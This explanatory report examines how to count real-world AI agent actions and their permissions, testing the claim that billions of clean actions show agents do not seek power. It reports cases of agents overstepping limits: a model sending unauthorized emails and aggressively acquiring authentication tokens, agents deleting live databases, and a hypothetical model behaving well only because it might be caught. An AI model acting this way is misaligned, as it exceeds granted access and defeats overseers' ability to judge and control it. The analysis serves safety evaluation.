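# Measuring how much AI agents do in the real world, and with what permissions

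## What "billions of agent actions" claims, and what has to be counted

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model calls a tool, for example to read a file, run a command or send an email. The software around it runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next step. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published for agents by February 2026 under one common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They range from file editors to tools that send cryptocurrency. Regulators want to know how much agents do with such tools, and people who argue about the dangers of AI cite the volume of agent activity as evidence.

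The usual argument is that agents have by now taken billions of actions, and that none of them has tried to gain power. Published versions are more careful and leave out the number.

The fullest statement comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic wrote that its previous models had been "deployed widely enough, including in relatively high-stakes use cases" that a model coherently pursuing misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) would probably have left warning signs. The passage gives no count of users, sessions or actions and cites no source for one. In an earlier post on agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against its own operator, Anthropic wrote that it was "not aware of instances" in real deployments of its own or other companies' models. That post gives no figure for the deployments either. It also describes tests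 in which models took harmful actions after testers had removed the ethical options.

The blogger agarriga makes a more sweeping version of this argument in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* The essay argues that current models are not capable enough to hide scheming in their written reasoning, and that because "we have never observed them scheming to take over the world", there is no reason to think they would suddenly start. It also gives no volume figure, so anyone who adds "billions" to this argument needs another source for the number.

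The date of the claim also matters. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report again has a section headed "Experience with prior models", next to one on deployment and usage patterns. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that by August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

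### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Agents have taken a very large number of actions.
2. In many of those actions the agent had the means to gain power: a password it could have kept, money it could have moved, a system it could have altered.
3. If an agent had used those means for ends of its own, somebody would have noticed.
4. Nobody has noticed such a case.
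5. So agents of this kind seldom or never seek power.
6. Later agents will be similar.

Only step 1 is about volume. Steps 2 and 3 are about permissions and oversight, and a large total does nothing to establish them.

How tightly a clean record, meaning one with no noticed attempts, limits the rate of attempts depends on the number of actions *N*, the share *s* in which the agent had the means to make an attempt, and the chance *d* that somebody notices one. If an agent with the means makes an attempt with probability *p*, the expected number of noticed attempts is *p* × *N* × *s* × *d*, and the chance of noticing none is about e to the power of minus that number. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any *p* above 3 / (*N* × *s* × *d*). For a billion actions, if every one offered the means and somebody would have caught every attempt, *p* is at most 3 in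 a billion. If one action in a thousand offered the means and somebody would have caught one attempt in ten (both invented figures), *p* could be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is a limit 10,000 times weaker from the same number of actions.

Even that is generous, because the formula treats actions as independent trials. A hundred actions within one piece of work share a model, a user and a context, so they are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The formula also fails for a model that holds back because it might get caught. Anthropic concedes that such a model is possible in principle and that good behaviour in deployment would not be enough evidence in that case. It considers the case very unlikely at current capability levels, because it would expect to see intermediate failures first.

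Step 4 requires a judgement about what to count. In the same report, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorized emails to complete a task and aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use. Anthropic interprets this behavior as overeagerness about assigned work, not as a sign of a hidden goal. Someone who classifies the token acquisition as power-seeking would start from a number above zero.

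No count can settle step 6. Anthropic says its argument is not fully general because it requires a previous model that was trained similarly and is not dramatically less capable, plus good visibility into how people used that model.

### One bug fix, counted five ways

"Action" has no agreed meaning, which becomes clear when we follow an agent through a small job. Suppose a developer sends a coding agent one message, asking it to fix a date parser that rejects 29 February.

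1. The model receives the message together with its standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools. It asks to read the file that holds the parser, and the software sends back the text.
2. The model asks for an edit to one line. The software makes the change and confirms it.
3. The model asks to run the tests. They pass, and the test output comes back.
4. The model asks for a commit, which records the change in the project's history on the developer's machine.
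5. The model writes the developer a short note about the change and asks for no further tool, so the loop ends.

This is one session, a series of turns in one continuous piece of work. It contains only one turn, which covers everything an agent does between one message from its user and the next. That turn took five model calls (requests to the AI model) and four tool calls (single uses of a tool).

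Counting tokens takes more care. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and companies measure and bill model use in tokens. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends it the whole conversation again each time. Suppose the opening material comes to 15,000 tokens, the file to 2,000, the test output to 1,000, and the confirmations of the edit and the commit to 100 each. The model writes 300 tokens to request the edit, 100 for each other tool request and 200 for its closing note. The five calls then take in 15,000, 17,100, 17,500, 18,600 and 18,800 tokens, or 87,000 together, and the model writes 800 more. Only 19,000 of those 87,800 tokens are new text. The other 78% are text the model has already processed. Companies charge less for these cached tokens, but most token totals include them.

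| Unit | Count in this bug fix | Bug fixes in "a billion" |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 1 billion |
| Turn | 1 | 1 billion |
| Tool call | 4 | 250 million |
| Model call | 5 | 200 million |
| Token | 87,800 | about 11,400 |

The token sizes are assumptions, but halving or doubling them would not close a gap of nearly five orders of magnitude.

The total for a real log also varies widely depending on what is counted. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers chose to make public through a logging tool named Entire. These sessions contain 229,000 user prompts, 2 million tool calls and 11.6 million logged events, which also include progress messages, tool results and traces of the model's reasoning. There are about 111 tool calls per session and nine per prompt. At the same ratio, a billion tool calls would be about nine million sessions, though these developers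 are early adopters who opted in, and other users may work differently.

The tool call is the most sensible basis for a count of actions, because an agent changes things outside the model only through its tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses this basis to study traffic on the company's public API, through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. But a count of tool calls gives equal weight to a call that reads a single line and one that runs a script emailing ten thousand customers. Stein separates perception tools, which read data, from reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Under that scheme, the bug fix contains one perception call and two clear actions, the edit and the commit. The test run is hard to classify because the code it runs may or may not modify something outside the agent.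 The bug fix therefore contains two or three actions under Stein's scheme, and four if every tool call counts.

Sampling by tool call also over-represents agents that work in many small steps. Anthropic notes that software work, which involves repeated file edits, therefore makes up a larger share of its sample than of deployments.

Sessions have a different problem because the company keeping the log decides what counts as a session. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset on GitHub's cloud coding agent, has a two-week surge, probably because GitHub briefly logged code-review requests as agent sessions.

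### Permission level, in four questions

Permission level is what an agent can change without further approval, given its tools, credentials and settings. Stein distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine what it can do, from its configuration, which determines how freely it does it. With the same tools, a coding agent may stop for approval at every step or complete the whole job without stopping. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting an agent's code and scoring it on impact, meaning the agent's actions and environment, and on oversight. Someone who has only a record of tool calls can assess much the same thing by asking four questions about each action.

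*Does it use real credentials?* A credential is a password, key or login token that lets the agent act on an account or system. Coding agents "work within the privilege level of the developer executing them", John Cranney of the security-training company Secure Code Warrior told Fortune (2025). By default, an agent can delete the customer database if the developer's account can. An agent can often reach the same data in more than one way. In an example from Stein, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with access tokens. Counting only uses of the Drive tool misses the other two routes.

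A count of agent actions involving credentials can include only the actions that use them or every action taken with credentials within reach. None of the four tool calls in the bug fix uses a password, yet on an ordinary laptop the agent could reach the developer's keys during all four. The restraint argument concerns what the agent could have taken, so it depends on the share of actions with credentials within reach. An estimate of direct harm depends on the share that used them. The two shares may differ enormously, so a figure has little value unless it is clear which share it measures.

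*Can it move money?* Transfers, trades, purchases and refunds all count. An agent that starts a hundred rented servers is a borderline case, because it runs up a bill without a payment tool. Whoever is counting has to decide in advance how to classify it. Simulated transactions are harder to spot. Anthropic found tool calls that ordered cryptocurrency trades but could not determine whether the trades went through.

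A count also has to separate actions that touch a production system, one that real users or customers depend on, from actions on a test copy. In cases that Stein cites, agents with production access have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Whether an action reaches production can depend on systems outside the agent. The commit in the bug fix stays on one laptop, but if the company's release system automatically ships every commit to customers, the same tool call changes a production system a few minutes later, and the agent's log has no record of that change.

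A person can supervise an agent by approving an action beforehand, or by following the work and stepping in when needed. Auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking first, removes only the approval. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, auto-approve more often than newcomers but also interrupt more often, which suggests that many of them still follow the work. An action is unsupervised when nobody approves it and nobody watches it happen. Review afterwards is worth recording separately, because it can catch a bad edit before release but cannot undo a sent email.

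The answers can change completely between runs of the same bug fix, even though each run counts as four tool calls. A testing team might run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, with no real credentials, money or production system and probably nobody watching. A developer might run it on a laptop with real credentials in reach, approving each step. Or a failed overnight test might start the agent in the cloud, with real keys and a release system that ships its commit while everyone is asleep.

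### Who holds the records

No single party can answer all four questions for more than its own corner of the activity.

| Record holder | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Each request to its own models, with the tools on offer, the tool calls and the results that come back | Which API requests belong to one session; whether an action was real or a test; human review further down the line; rivals' models |
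| Product maker, such as the maker of a coding agent | Whole sessions, settings, approvals and interruptions | Other products; what happens to the work after it leaves the product |
| Gateway, a service such as OpenRouter that passes requests to many companies' models | Requests and tokens across those companies | Traffic that goes to a model company directly; approvals; effects |
| Website or platform that the agent visits | The request that arrives, the account behind it and the change it makes | The instructions behind the visit; often, whether the visitor is an agent at all |
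| Customer who runs the agent | Credentials, invoices, production logs, staff on duty | Anything outside its own organisation |

The same company can hold more than one of these positions. Anthropic sees whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Its judgements about API traffic come from Claude reading the context of each tool call, and in manual checks, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Customers could answer the permission questions but have little reason to publish their logs. When a customer runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, no model company or gateway has any record of that use.

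Outside researchers can fill some of this gap with download counts for agent tools, although Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded.

The logs also overlap. Suppose the bug-fixing agent reaches its model through a gateway and the developer then uploads the commit to GitHub. The gateway logs five model calls, the model company logs the same five, the product maker logs four tool calls and GitHub logs one commit. Adding up the records gives fifteen "actions" for a job that took four tool calls.

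## Counting tool calls from companies' own records

Of the record holders, the maker of a coding agent comes closest to having a plain list of tool calls. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed logs from the first week of June 2026 for the agent in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Its maker, GitHub, is a site where many programmers keep their code, and is owned by Microsoft. Five of the six researchers work at Microsoft, and the sixth did the work as an intern there. They wanted to help engineers run the servers behind such agents more efficiently, and they describe the study as the first of a coding agent at this scale.

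The logs hold the time and duration of each model call and tool call, the token counts, the name of the model or tool, and whether the call succeeded. Anonymous identifiers let the researchers link calls into turns and sessions. They did not collect prompts, files, code or the arguments passed to tools, such as which command to run. All the records come from the United States and from two Microsoft programs for writing code, Visual Studio and VS Code.

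| Unit | Count in the week |
|---|---|
| Users | 3.2 million |
| Sessions | 13.5 million |
| Turns | 95.1 million |
| Model calls | 760.5 million |
| Tool calls | 774.7 million |
| Tokens sent to the models | 44.9 trillion |
| Tokens the models wrote | 39.3 billion |

### A floor under "billions"

At 774.7 million tool calls a week, the Copilot agent would make about 40 billion in a year (774.7 million × 52 = 40.3 billion). This estimate is based on one week, so an actual year's total may differ. That Monday-to-Sunday week had no American public holiday, so it may have been slightly busier than average. Liu and colleagues say the patterns they found held from January to June 2026, but they give no volumes for the other months, so the growth in use is unknown.

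The claim of "billions of agent actions" does not depend on the multiplication. At the June rate, Copilot makes two billion tool calls in about eighteen days. That rate leaves out Copilot users abroad, Copilot's agent on GitHub's own servers, and every other company's agents.

The figure of 774.7 million is a lower limit for one product. There is no basis for scaling it up, because Liu and colleagues describe their sampling in two ways. They say they analysed only a sample "except when computing aggregate metrics", which suggests that the totals are complete, but they caption the table of totals as statistics of the sampled dataset. If the totals are a sample, the real American figure is larger by a factor they do not disclose.

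### What the tool calls did

Liu and colleagues list the fifteen most-used tools with their shares of all tool calls. Grouping the tools by name gives this breakdown:

| Group | Tools in it | Share | Calls in the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Opening a file (35.0% alone), searching code or file names, listing errors, files, symbols and projects | 51.9% | 402 million |
| Editing | Replacing text, applying a patch, creating or editing a file | 19.2% | 149 million |
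| Terminal commands | Running any command in the developer's terminal | 17.0% | 132 million |
| Builds | Turning the code into a working program | 4.9% | 38 million |
| Planning | Updating the agent's own to-do list | 2.3% | 18 million |
| Everything else | Mostly custom tools | 4.6% | 36 million |

More than half of the week's "actions" were an agent looking at something. Reading changes nothing, though it can still matter because a file may contain a password. Edits change project files, but a developer who keeps a project history can usually reverse them.

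A terminal command can do nearly anything the developer's account allows, such as running a test, uploading files, deleting a folder elsewhere on the machine or logging in to a company server. The terminal is the only built-in tool likely to reach beyond the project. It is called 132 million times a week, or about 6.8 billion times a year at that rate.

The number of commands that did reach outside is probably far lower, since ordinary coding involves many test runs and file listings. Nobody can work out that number from these logs, because they record that the agent ran a command but not which one, so listing a folder and wiping a database leave the same entry.

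Two smaller groups, custom tool calls and builds, could also have outside effects. A custom tool may connect the agent to email or a company database, and a build may run scripts that download or publish software. Counting all of these calls raises the weekly figure from 132 million to about 205 million, or 26.5% of all tool calls. A careful estimate would include both figures as limits on the number of opportunities for outside effects, not as measures of the effects themselves.

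The total also includes failed calls. Reading tools almost always succeed, but the success rate falls to roughly 73% for terminal commands, builds and one of the editing tools. At that rate, about 36 million of the week's terminal commands failed. An estimate of effects should exclude most failed calls, but not all, because a command can change something before it fails. An estimate for the restraint argument should include them, because attempts to do something harmful are relevant there even if they fail.

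### Long sessions and repeated attempts

The median session had 13 tool calls, but the mean was 43.6. The 75th percentile was 45.6, so almost three in four sessions had fewer tool calls than the mean. One in ten had more than 111.

Only the mean is useful for estimating a total. Multiplying 13.5 million sessions by the median gives 176 million tool calls, less than a quarter of the number Liu and colleagues report. But the mean of 44 tool calls per session is a poor guide to how busy a typical session is, because it is more than three times the median.

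Long sessions account for much of the tool use. When a session gets too long for the model to take in at once, the agent summarises the older part and carries on. This happened in 7.8% of sessions, which made 38.9% of all tool calls. Based on the week's totals, these sessions averaged about 286 tool calls each, compared with 38 for the others.

Many tool calls also belong to repeated attempts at the same job. Liu and colleagues class 9.1% of turns as loops in which tools keep failing and the agent keeps retrying. These turns have a median of 34 rounds of tool calls. Across 95.1 million turns, that is about 8.7 million loops and roughly 290 million tool calls, more than a third of the week's total. In another 20.2% of turns, the agent called no tools and so took no action.

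These figures affect how tightly a clean record limits how often agents could be trying to gain power, because 34 tries at making one build pass are much closer to one trial than to 34. At the June rate, a year contains 40 billion tool calls but only about 4.9 billion turns and 700 million sessions. Using sessions instead of tool calls for *N* weakens the limit by a factor of about 57, before accounting for permissions.

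### Why "87% agent-initiated" does not mean 87% unsupervised

Liu and colleagues report that agents initiated 87% of model calls and users 13%. The blogger Vaughan (2026) used the split as a headline, *87% Agent, 13% Human*, which readers could easily take to mean that people were absent from 87% of the work.

The first model call after a user's message is classified as user-initiated, and every later call in that turn as agent-initiated. The agent-initiated share is therefore 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the mean number of model calls per turn. With 760.5 million calls over 95.1 million turns, *c* is about 8 and the share is 87.5%.

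In the earlier bug fix, the agent made five model calls in one turn, so the share is 80%. It would be the same whether the developer approved every edit and command by hand or the job ran unattended at night.

The same formula fits other Microsoft products. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) studies traces from Microsoft 365, the company's office software, where "internal" calls correspond to agent-initiated ones. Deep Research averages 9.38 model calls per turn, and 89.3% of its calls are internal. Enterprise chat averages 2.49 calls per turn, and 59.9% are internal. Both shares match 1 − 1/*c* to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An office chat assistant can thus be "60% agent-initiated" while its user waits for the answer.

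The Copilot logs contain some hints about whether people were present. Traffic reached four to five times the baseline in the daytime and fell sharply overnight and at weekends, which suggests that people at work started most of the sessions. The median turn lasted just over a minute, short enough for a developer to wait for it. The logs also record which turns the user cancelled. Liu and colleagues used this to predict how long a session would stay idle, but they do not report how often users cancelled. Nor do they report approvals, which are also needed to measure supervision properly.

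### Where the study's numbers disagree

Liu and colleagues report a total of 95 trillion tokens for the week in their abstract, but the input and output tokens in their table of totals add up to 44.9 trillion, less than half that number.

The obvious explanations don't account for the gap. Counting cached tokens twice could at most double the input, to 89.8 trillion. The table leaves out reasoning tokens, but these would have to average about 66,000 per call to make up the difference, while the median call produced 247 tokens of output. Somebody may have copied the wrong figure, since the table gives 95.1 as the number of turns in millions, but this is a guess.

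Liu and colleagues repeat the larger number anyway in the summary on Microsoft's website. Vaughan used 44.9 trillion tokens in the first blog post, but a week later put 95 trillion in the headline of *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026). Using this study to convert tokens into actions gives about 58,000 tokens per tool call with the smaller figure and 123,000 with the larger.

The session averages do not match the totals either. Dividing 774.7 million tool calls by 13.5 million sessions gives 57 per session, but Liu and colleagues report a mean of 43.6. Their daily averages are lower still, at 23 to 29 on weekdays and 28 to 34 at weekends. The median is 13 in the summary table but 19 or 20 in the chart it summarises. Different subsamples could explain some of these gaps, as could sessions that ran past midnight, if the daily averages split them in two.

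*TraceLab* (2026) and SWE-chat, the collection of public coding sessions, are smaller datasets that provide an outside comparison. *TraceLab* covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over roughly eight months.

| Source | Tool calls per session | Tool calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, averages by day | 23–34 | not given |
| Copilot, summary of sessions | 43.6 | 7.6 |
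| Copilot, totals divided | 57 | 8.1 |
| SWE-chat | 111 | about 9 |
| *TraceLab* | about 100 | 10.8 |

The per-session rates vary by a factor of almost five, while the per-turn rates fall between 7.6 and 10.8. That makes sense because a session lasts as long as a developer keeps using it, whereas a turn is a single request. When a company publishes both counts, turns are the better basis for estimating tool calls.

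Despite the disagreements, the study's own numbers imply 16 to 40 billion tool calls a year. The low end comes from multiplying the lowest daily average, 23 tool calls per session, by 13.5 million sessions a week, which gives about 310 million calls a week.

The researchers did not collect arguments, prompts or approvals, so their data cannot be used to answer the four permission questions for any tool call. Liu and colleagues plan to release cleaned traces, which would let outsiders settle the arithmetic but probably not the permission questions.

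### Salesforce's agentic work units

Other companies publish totals with far less detail behind them. Four checks are enough to judge most of them:

1. Apply the company's definition to a job whose steps are known. If the definition allows several answers, the total cannot serve as a count of actions.
2. Subtract each running total from the next and compare the result with the figure for that period.
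3. Look for products that joined or left the count.
4. Find someone outside the company who would notice a wrong number, such as a customer who pays per unit or a researcher who has the logs.

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, has the most prominent count. It covers Agentforce, the company's agent product, and AI features in Slack, its workplace chat service. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* introduced the measure as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". In the same passage, the company says a unit is a prompt processed, a reasoning chain completed or a tool invoked.

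The bug fix could be one unit or fourteen, depending on how units are counted. It is one unit if the whole task counts as one, and four if only tool calls count. Adding one prompt and one completed reasoning chain makes six. If each of the five model calls processes a prompt and completes a reasoning chain, the total is fourteen.

The published definition counts a completed reasoning chain as a unit, but Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, described the units in the company's results for the quarter to January 2026 as moments where AI "wasn't just reasoning" (Salesforce, 2026). Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q2 FY 2027* describes them more narrowly, as tasks that agents carry out in production, such as resolving a customer's case or updating a record. Resolving one case might take a dozen tool calls, so the count would be lower than the number of tool calls under this narrower definition,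 but could be higher under the published one. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the count up or down to estimate tool calls.

The running totals come from the company's announcements and quarterly results:

| Quarter ending (2026) | Units to date | Units in the quarter | Rise since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 2.4 billion | 771 million | – |
| 30 April | 3.8 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
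| 31 July | 7.0 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 31 October | 15.2 billion | 7.2 billion | 8.2 billion |

The last two columns should agree, but they match only for the quarter to July. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* gives the April figures, which show the total growing by 200 million less than the count for that quarter. In the quarter to October, the total grew by a billion more than the quarter's count. Rounding is too small to explain either gap.

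A change in what Salesforce counts probably explains the October gap. Salesforce described the July total as covering Agentforce and Slack. In the October results, Salesforce (2026) counts units across the whole Salesforce platform and says the quarter's figure now includes two more agents, Fin and Qualified. If the company also added their past activity to the running total, that could explain the missing billion. The rise from 3.2 to 7.2 billion units in one quarter is then partly due to the broader count, and like-for-like growth is unknown.

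Service agents, which handle customers' requests, produced 232 million of the 1.6 billion units in the quarter to April, or about 15%. Much of the rest came from assistants for employees and from AI features in Slack, such as search and file summaries.

Small changes to the definition could also change the total greatly. Salesforce (2026) reports that its core products handled nearly one trillion ordinary API calls (requests from one piece of software to another) in the quarter to April. That is about 600 for every work unit. Salesforce can count an API call by an agent as a work unit, so the total depends heavily on which calls it attributes to agents.

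Outsiders have little to check the count against. An article on longform.social says it is unclear what qualifies as a unit, how consistently anyone verifies it across customers, or where customers can see it. The nearest billed measure is Flex Credits, which customers use to pay for some of Salesforce's AI services. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports Benioff saying that use of the credits rose nearly 150% in the quarter to October. The work units rose 125%. Customers look at their bills, so the rise in credits is some evidence that activity grew quickly, but it does not show how many tool calls there were.

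### Users, lines of code and registered agents

Salesforce said in its October results that weekly calls to its MCP servers, the services through which outside agents use Salesforce's tools, grew more than sixfold in the quarter. This may be the most useful figure in the results, and it counts tool calls in the ordinary sense. But the company gave no starting number, so the weekly total could be sixty thousand calls or six billion.

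Makers of coding agents and agent platforms can advertise their size in other units, and each has its own weakness as a count of actions:

| Headline figure | One unit | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly users | A person who used the product at least once | Very little; survey results can show whether the figure is plausible |
| Lines of accepted code | One line that a developer kept | Only code that ends up in public projects |
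| Registered agents | One account or entry in a directory | The entry itself, where the directory is public, but seldom whether the agent has ever acted |
| Tool calls | One use of a tool | Everything, if the company releases the logs |

The Copilot data show that the number of users is a poor basis for estimating the number of tool calls. Users made a mean of 242 tool calls each in the week, but 7.6% of them never invoked a tool, and the median user had only 11 turns. Multiplying another company's user count by 242 would assume that its customers include the same mix of heavy and light users as Copilot's.

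Lines of code are a poor measure of tool calls because one edit may write one line or a thousand, and reading files or running commands writes none. The number of registered agents is also a poor measure, because an agent may have made a million tool calls or none, and one person can register many agents.

The number of turns is the most useful figure a company could publish for Codex, Claude Code or Cursor. At the per-turn rates from Copilot, SWE-chat and *TraceLab*, 100 million turns a week would mean roughly 760 million to 1.1 billion tool calls. *TraceLab* already supplies rates for Codex and Claude Code, from traces that Liu and colleagues describe as released, but it covers only 43 developers, so it can't be used to estimate the two products' total turns.

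## Estimating actions from token totals

Companies that run AI models rarely publish turn counts, but they often publish token totals. They have to meter tokens to bill for them, and the totals make good announcements because they are large and grow fast. Anyone with an account on the gateway OpenRouter can use its *Data API* to download each day's token totals for the fifty most-used public models, plus one combined row for all the others.

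Token totals are the easiest evidence to find and the least direct. Estimating tool calls from a token total requires two more numbers: the share of the tokens that agents used and the average number of tokens per tool call. The average is harder to estimate because it rises as sessions get longer.

### The re-reading effect

In the bug fix, each model call read the whole conversation again, and the same happens at every step of a longer session. Let *C* be the starting context, meaning the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's first message. Let *d* be the number of tokens each step adds, mostly the result that the tool returns. The first call reads *C* tokens, the second reads *C* + *d*, the third *C* + 2*d*, and call number *N* reads *C* + (*N* − 1)*d*. Added together, *N* steps consume

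*N*·*C* + *d*·*N*(*N* − 1)/2

prompt tokens, the tokens that go into the model as opposed to those it writes. The first part of the sum grows in line with the number of steps. The second part grows roughly with its square, because the model reads each new piece of text again at every later step.

With *C* = 20,000 and *d* = 2,000, and one tool call per step, the formula gives:

| Steps in the session | Prompt tokens | Tokens per step | Share the model had already read |
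|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120,000 | 24,000 | 77% |
| 10 | 290,000 | 29,000 | 87% |
| 15 | 510,000 | 34,000 | 91% |
| 40 | 2.36 million | 59,000 | 96% |
| 100 | 11.9 million | 119,000 | 98% |

Going from 15 steps to 100 multiplies the actions by 6.7 and the tokens by 23. Using token growth to measure activity growth therefore overstates the increase in actions by a factor of 3.5, even when the data contain no errors.

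Spending rises less steeply than token totals as sessions get longer, because most of the tokens are cached. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. At those prices, and if every repeated token is cached, input for the 100-step session costs about 15 times as much as for the 15-step one. Spending on a single model therefore tracks the number of actions a little better than token totals do. Spending across a whole market doesn't, because prices change too much. According to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, the average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026.

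Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. Summarising the conversation, as happens in Copilot's longest sessions, shortens the prompt. If an agent summarises at 200,000 tokens and cuts the prompt to 30,000, each later cycle averages about 115,000 tokens per step, so the number of tokens per action levels off instead of continuing to rise. Some agents also hand parts of a job to helper agents, which start with a short context and use fewer tokens per step.

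A model can also request several tools in one call. In the June logs from GitHub Copilot, most turns presumably ended with a model call that requested no tool, like the closing note in the bug fix. Excluding one such call per turn leaves about 665 million model calls, which requested 775 million tool calls, or 1.16 each. Copilot's tokens per model call (59,000) and per tool call (58,000) are close because the calls that requested no tool nearly offset those that requested several. An agent that sends twenty web searches at once would use far fewer tokens per tool call.

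### What OpenRouter publishes

OpenRouter cannot see whether a person or a program is behind a request, so it estimates this from behaviour. Each month, it labels every API key (a code sent with each request that identifies the customer's account) as agentic, human or mixed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* quotes OpenRouter's description of the method as a "7-signal weighted composite score". OpenRouter names three of the signals in its newsletter: how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly one request follows another, since people pause to read, think and type between requests and agents mostly don't.

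On 6 February 2026, agentic keys used more tokens than human keys for the first time. By August, a chart by Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, showed agents using 7.3 trillion tokens and humans using 1.4 trillion. Agent use had risen 14-fold since the crossover, and human use 2.8-fold.

The chart's caption describes these as seven-day averages, which leaves open whether 7.3 trillion tokens is a daily or weekly amount. At 58,000 tokens per tool call, the agents made 880 million calls a week if it is daily and 126 million if it is weekly. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese article on the same chart, gives the 7.3 trillion without a period and a few lines later puts OpenRouter's total at 28 trillion tokens a week, so a reader could easily get the period wrong.

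The figures are per day. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that OpenRouter handled 47.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 June, so if the figures were weekly, traffic would have fallen sharply by August, when it had in fact grown. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* that OpenRouter was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day in August, and estimates about 115 trillion for the week to 6 September from its public chart. In early September, OpenRouter's home page also advertised more than 300 trillion tokens a month, or about 10 trillion a day.

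Walker reports a weekly total of 164 trillion tokens for late September, including 131 trillion from agentic keys and 18 trillion from human ones.

The October figures come from EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The total was 790 trillion tokens, up 37% on September and nearly 25 times January's. Agentic keys accounted for 76% of it, against 8% a year earlier. These are second-hand numbers, but they fit the ones that OpenRouter has published itself:

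- October's 790 trillion is 25.5 trillion a day, a little above the 23.4 trillion a day of late September.
- A 37% rise puts September at about 577 trillion, or 19 trillion a day. That falls between the 16 trillion a day at the start of the month and the 23 trillion at the end.
- January comes out at about 32 trillion, or 1 trillion a day. In early February, agents and humans were each using about half a trillion a day.

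The agentic share fits less well, since 131 trillion of 164 trillion tokens is 80%. The share may have fallen in October, or the two totals may cover different traffic. For instance, OpenRouter leaves resellers out of the charts in its newsletter, and EconoTimes doesn't mention resellers.

### What the labels can get wrong

Each label applies to a whole key, so if a company uses one key for both a customer chatbot and a coding agent, all of that key's tokens go into one category. OpenRouter also assigns labels again each month, so part of the rise from 8% to 76% may come from keys that changed category. If a customer uses its key for chat in March and adds an agent in April, all of its April tokens, including those from chat, could be counted as agentic.

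Some automated traffic involves no actions. For example, 一色 runs a program that calls models through OpenRouter every day to translate the titles of research papers. These requests may well arrive in quick succession, but the translations use no tools. If such a key is labeled agentic, it adds tokens but no tool calls. Conversely, the mixed keys certainly include some agents. Those mixed keys carried about 15 trillion tokens a week in late September, which is what remains of the 164 trillion after subtracting the agentic and human keys.

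Missed agents add less uncertainty to a count of actions than the number of tokens per tool call, which is uncertain by a factor of six. If every token on OpenRouter in October belonged to an agent, the agent total would rise from 600 trillion to 790 trillion, or by about a third. Non-agent traffic on agentic keys could lower the total by an unknown amount, though OpenRouter's use of tool calls as a signal should limit that.

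The labels, like Copilot's "agent-initiated" share, don't measure supervision. Business token use drops on Sundays about as much as card spending does, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

### Cached tokens as a sign of agent use

Many token totals aren't split between agents and people. The share of cached tokens can partly make up for that, because agents repeatedly re-read the same text. In September, cached prompts made up just under 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter's agentic keys, and text written by the models, including their reasoning, made up only about 1%. On human keys, most tokens were new prompt text, and the models' own writing made up around 12%. A total that is nearly 90% cached is therefore very unlikely to come from people asking one-off questions.

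The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenRouter, put the agents' cached share for August at over 85%, while Walker put it at nearly 70%. 凤凰网 explains that a16z measured the share of all tokens and Walker took the average across requests, so both figures can be right. For example, if one request has 20,000 tokens, half of them cached, and another has 180,000 tokens, 90% of them cached, the average of the two shares is 70%, but 86% of all the tokens are cached. Long requests account for most of the tokens, so anyone working from a token total needs the share of all tokens.

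The cached share might also give a rough estimate of session length. In the table above, 87% corresponds to a session of about ten steps with 29,000 tokens each. Tom's Hardware also mentions a call-centre consultancy where old conversation made up 96% of the input to its own Claude Code agents, which would mean about forty steps.

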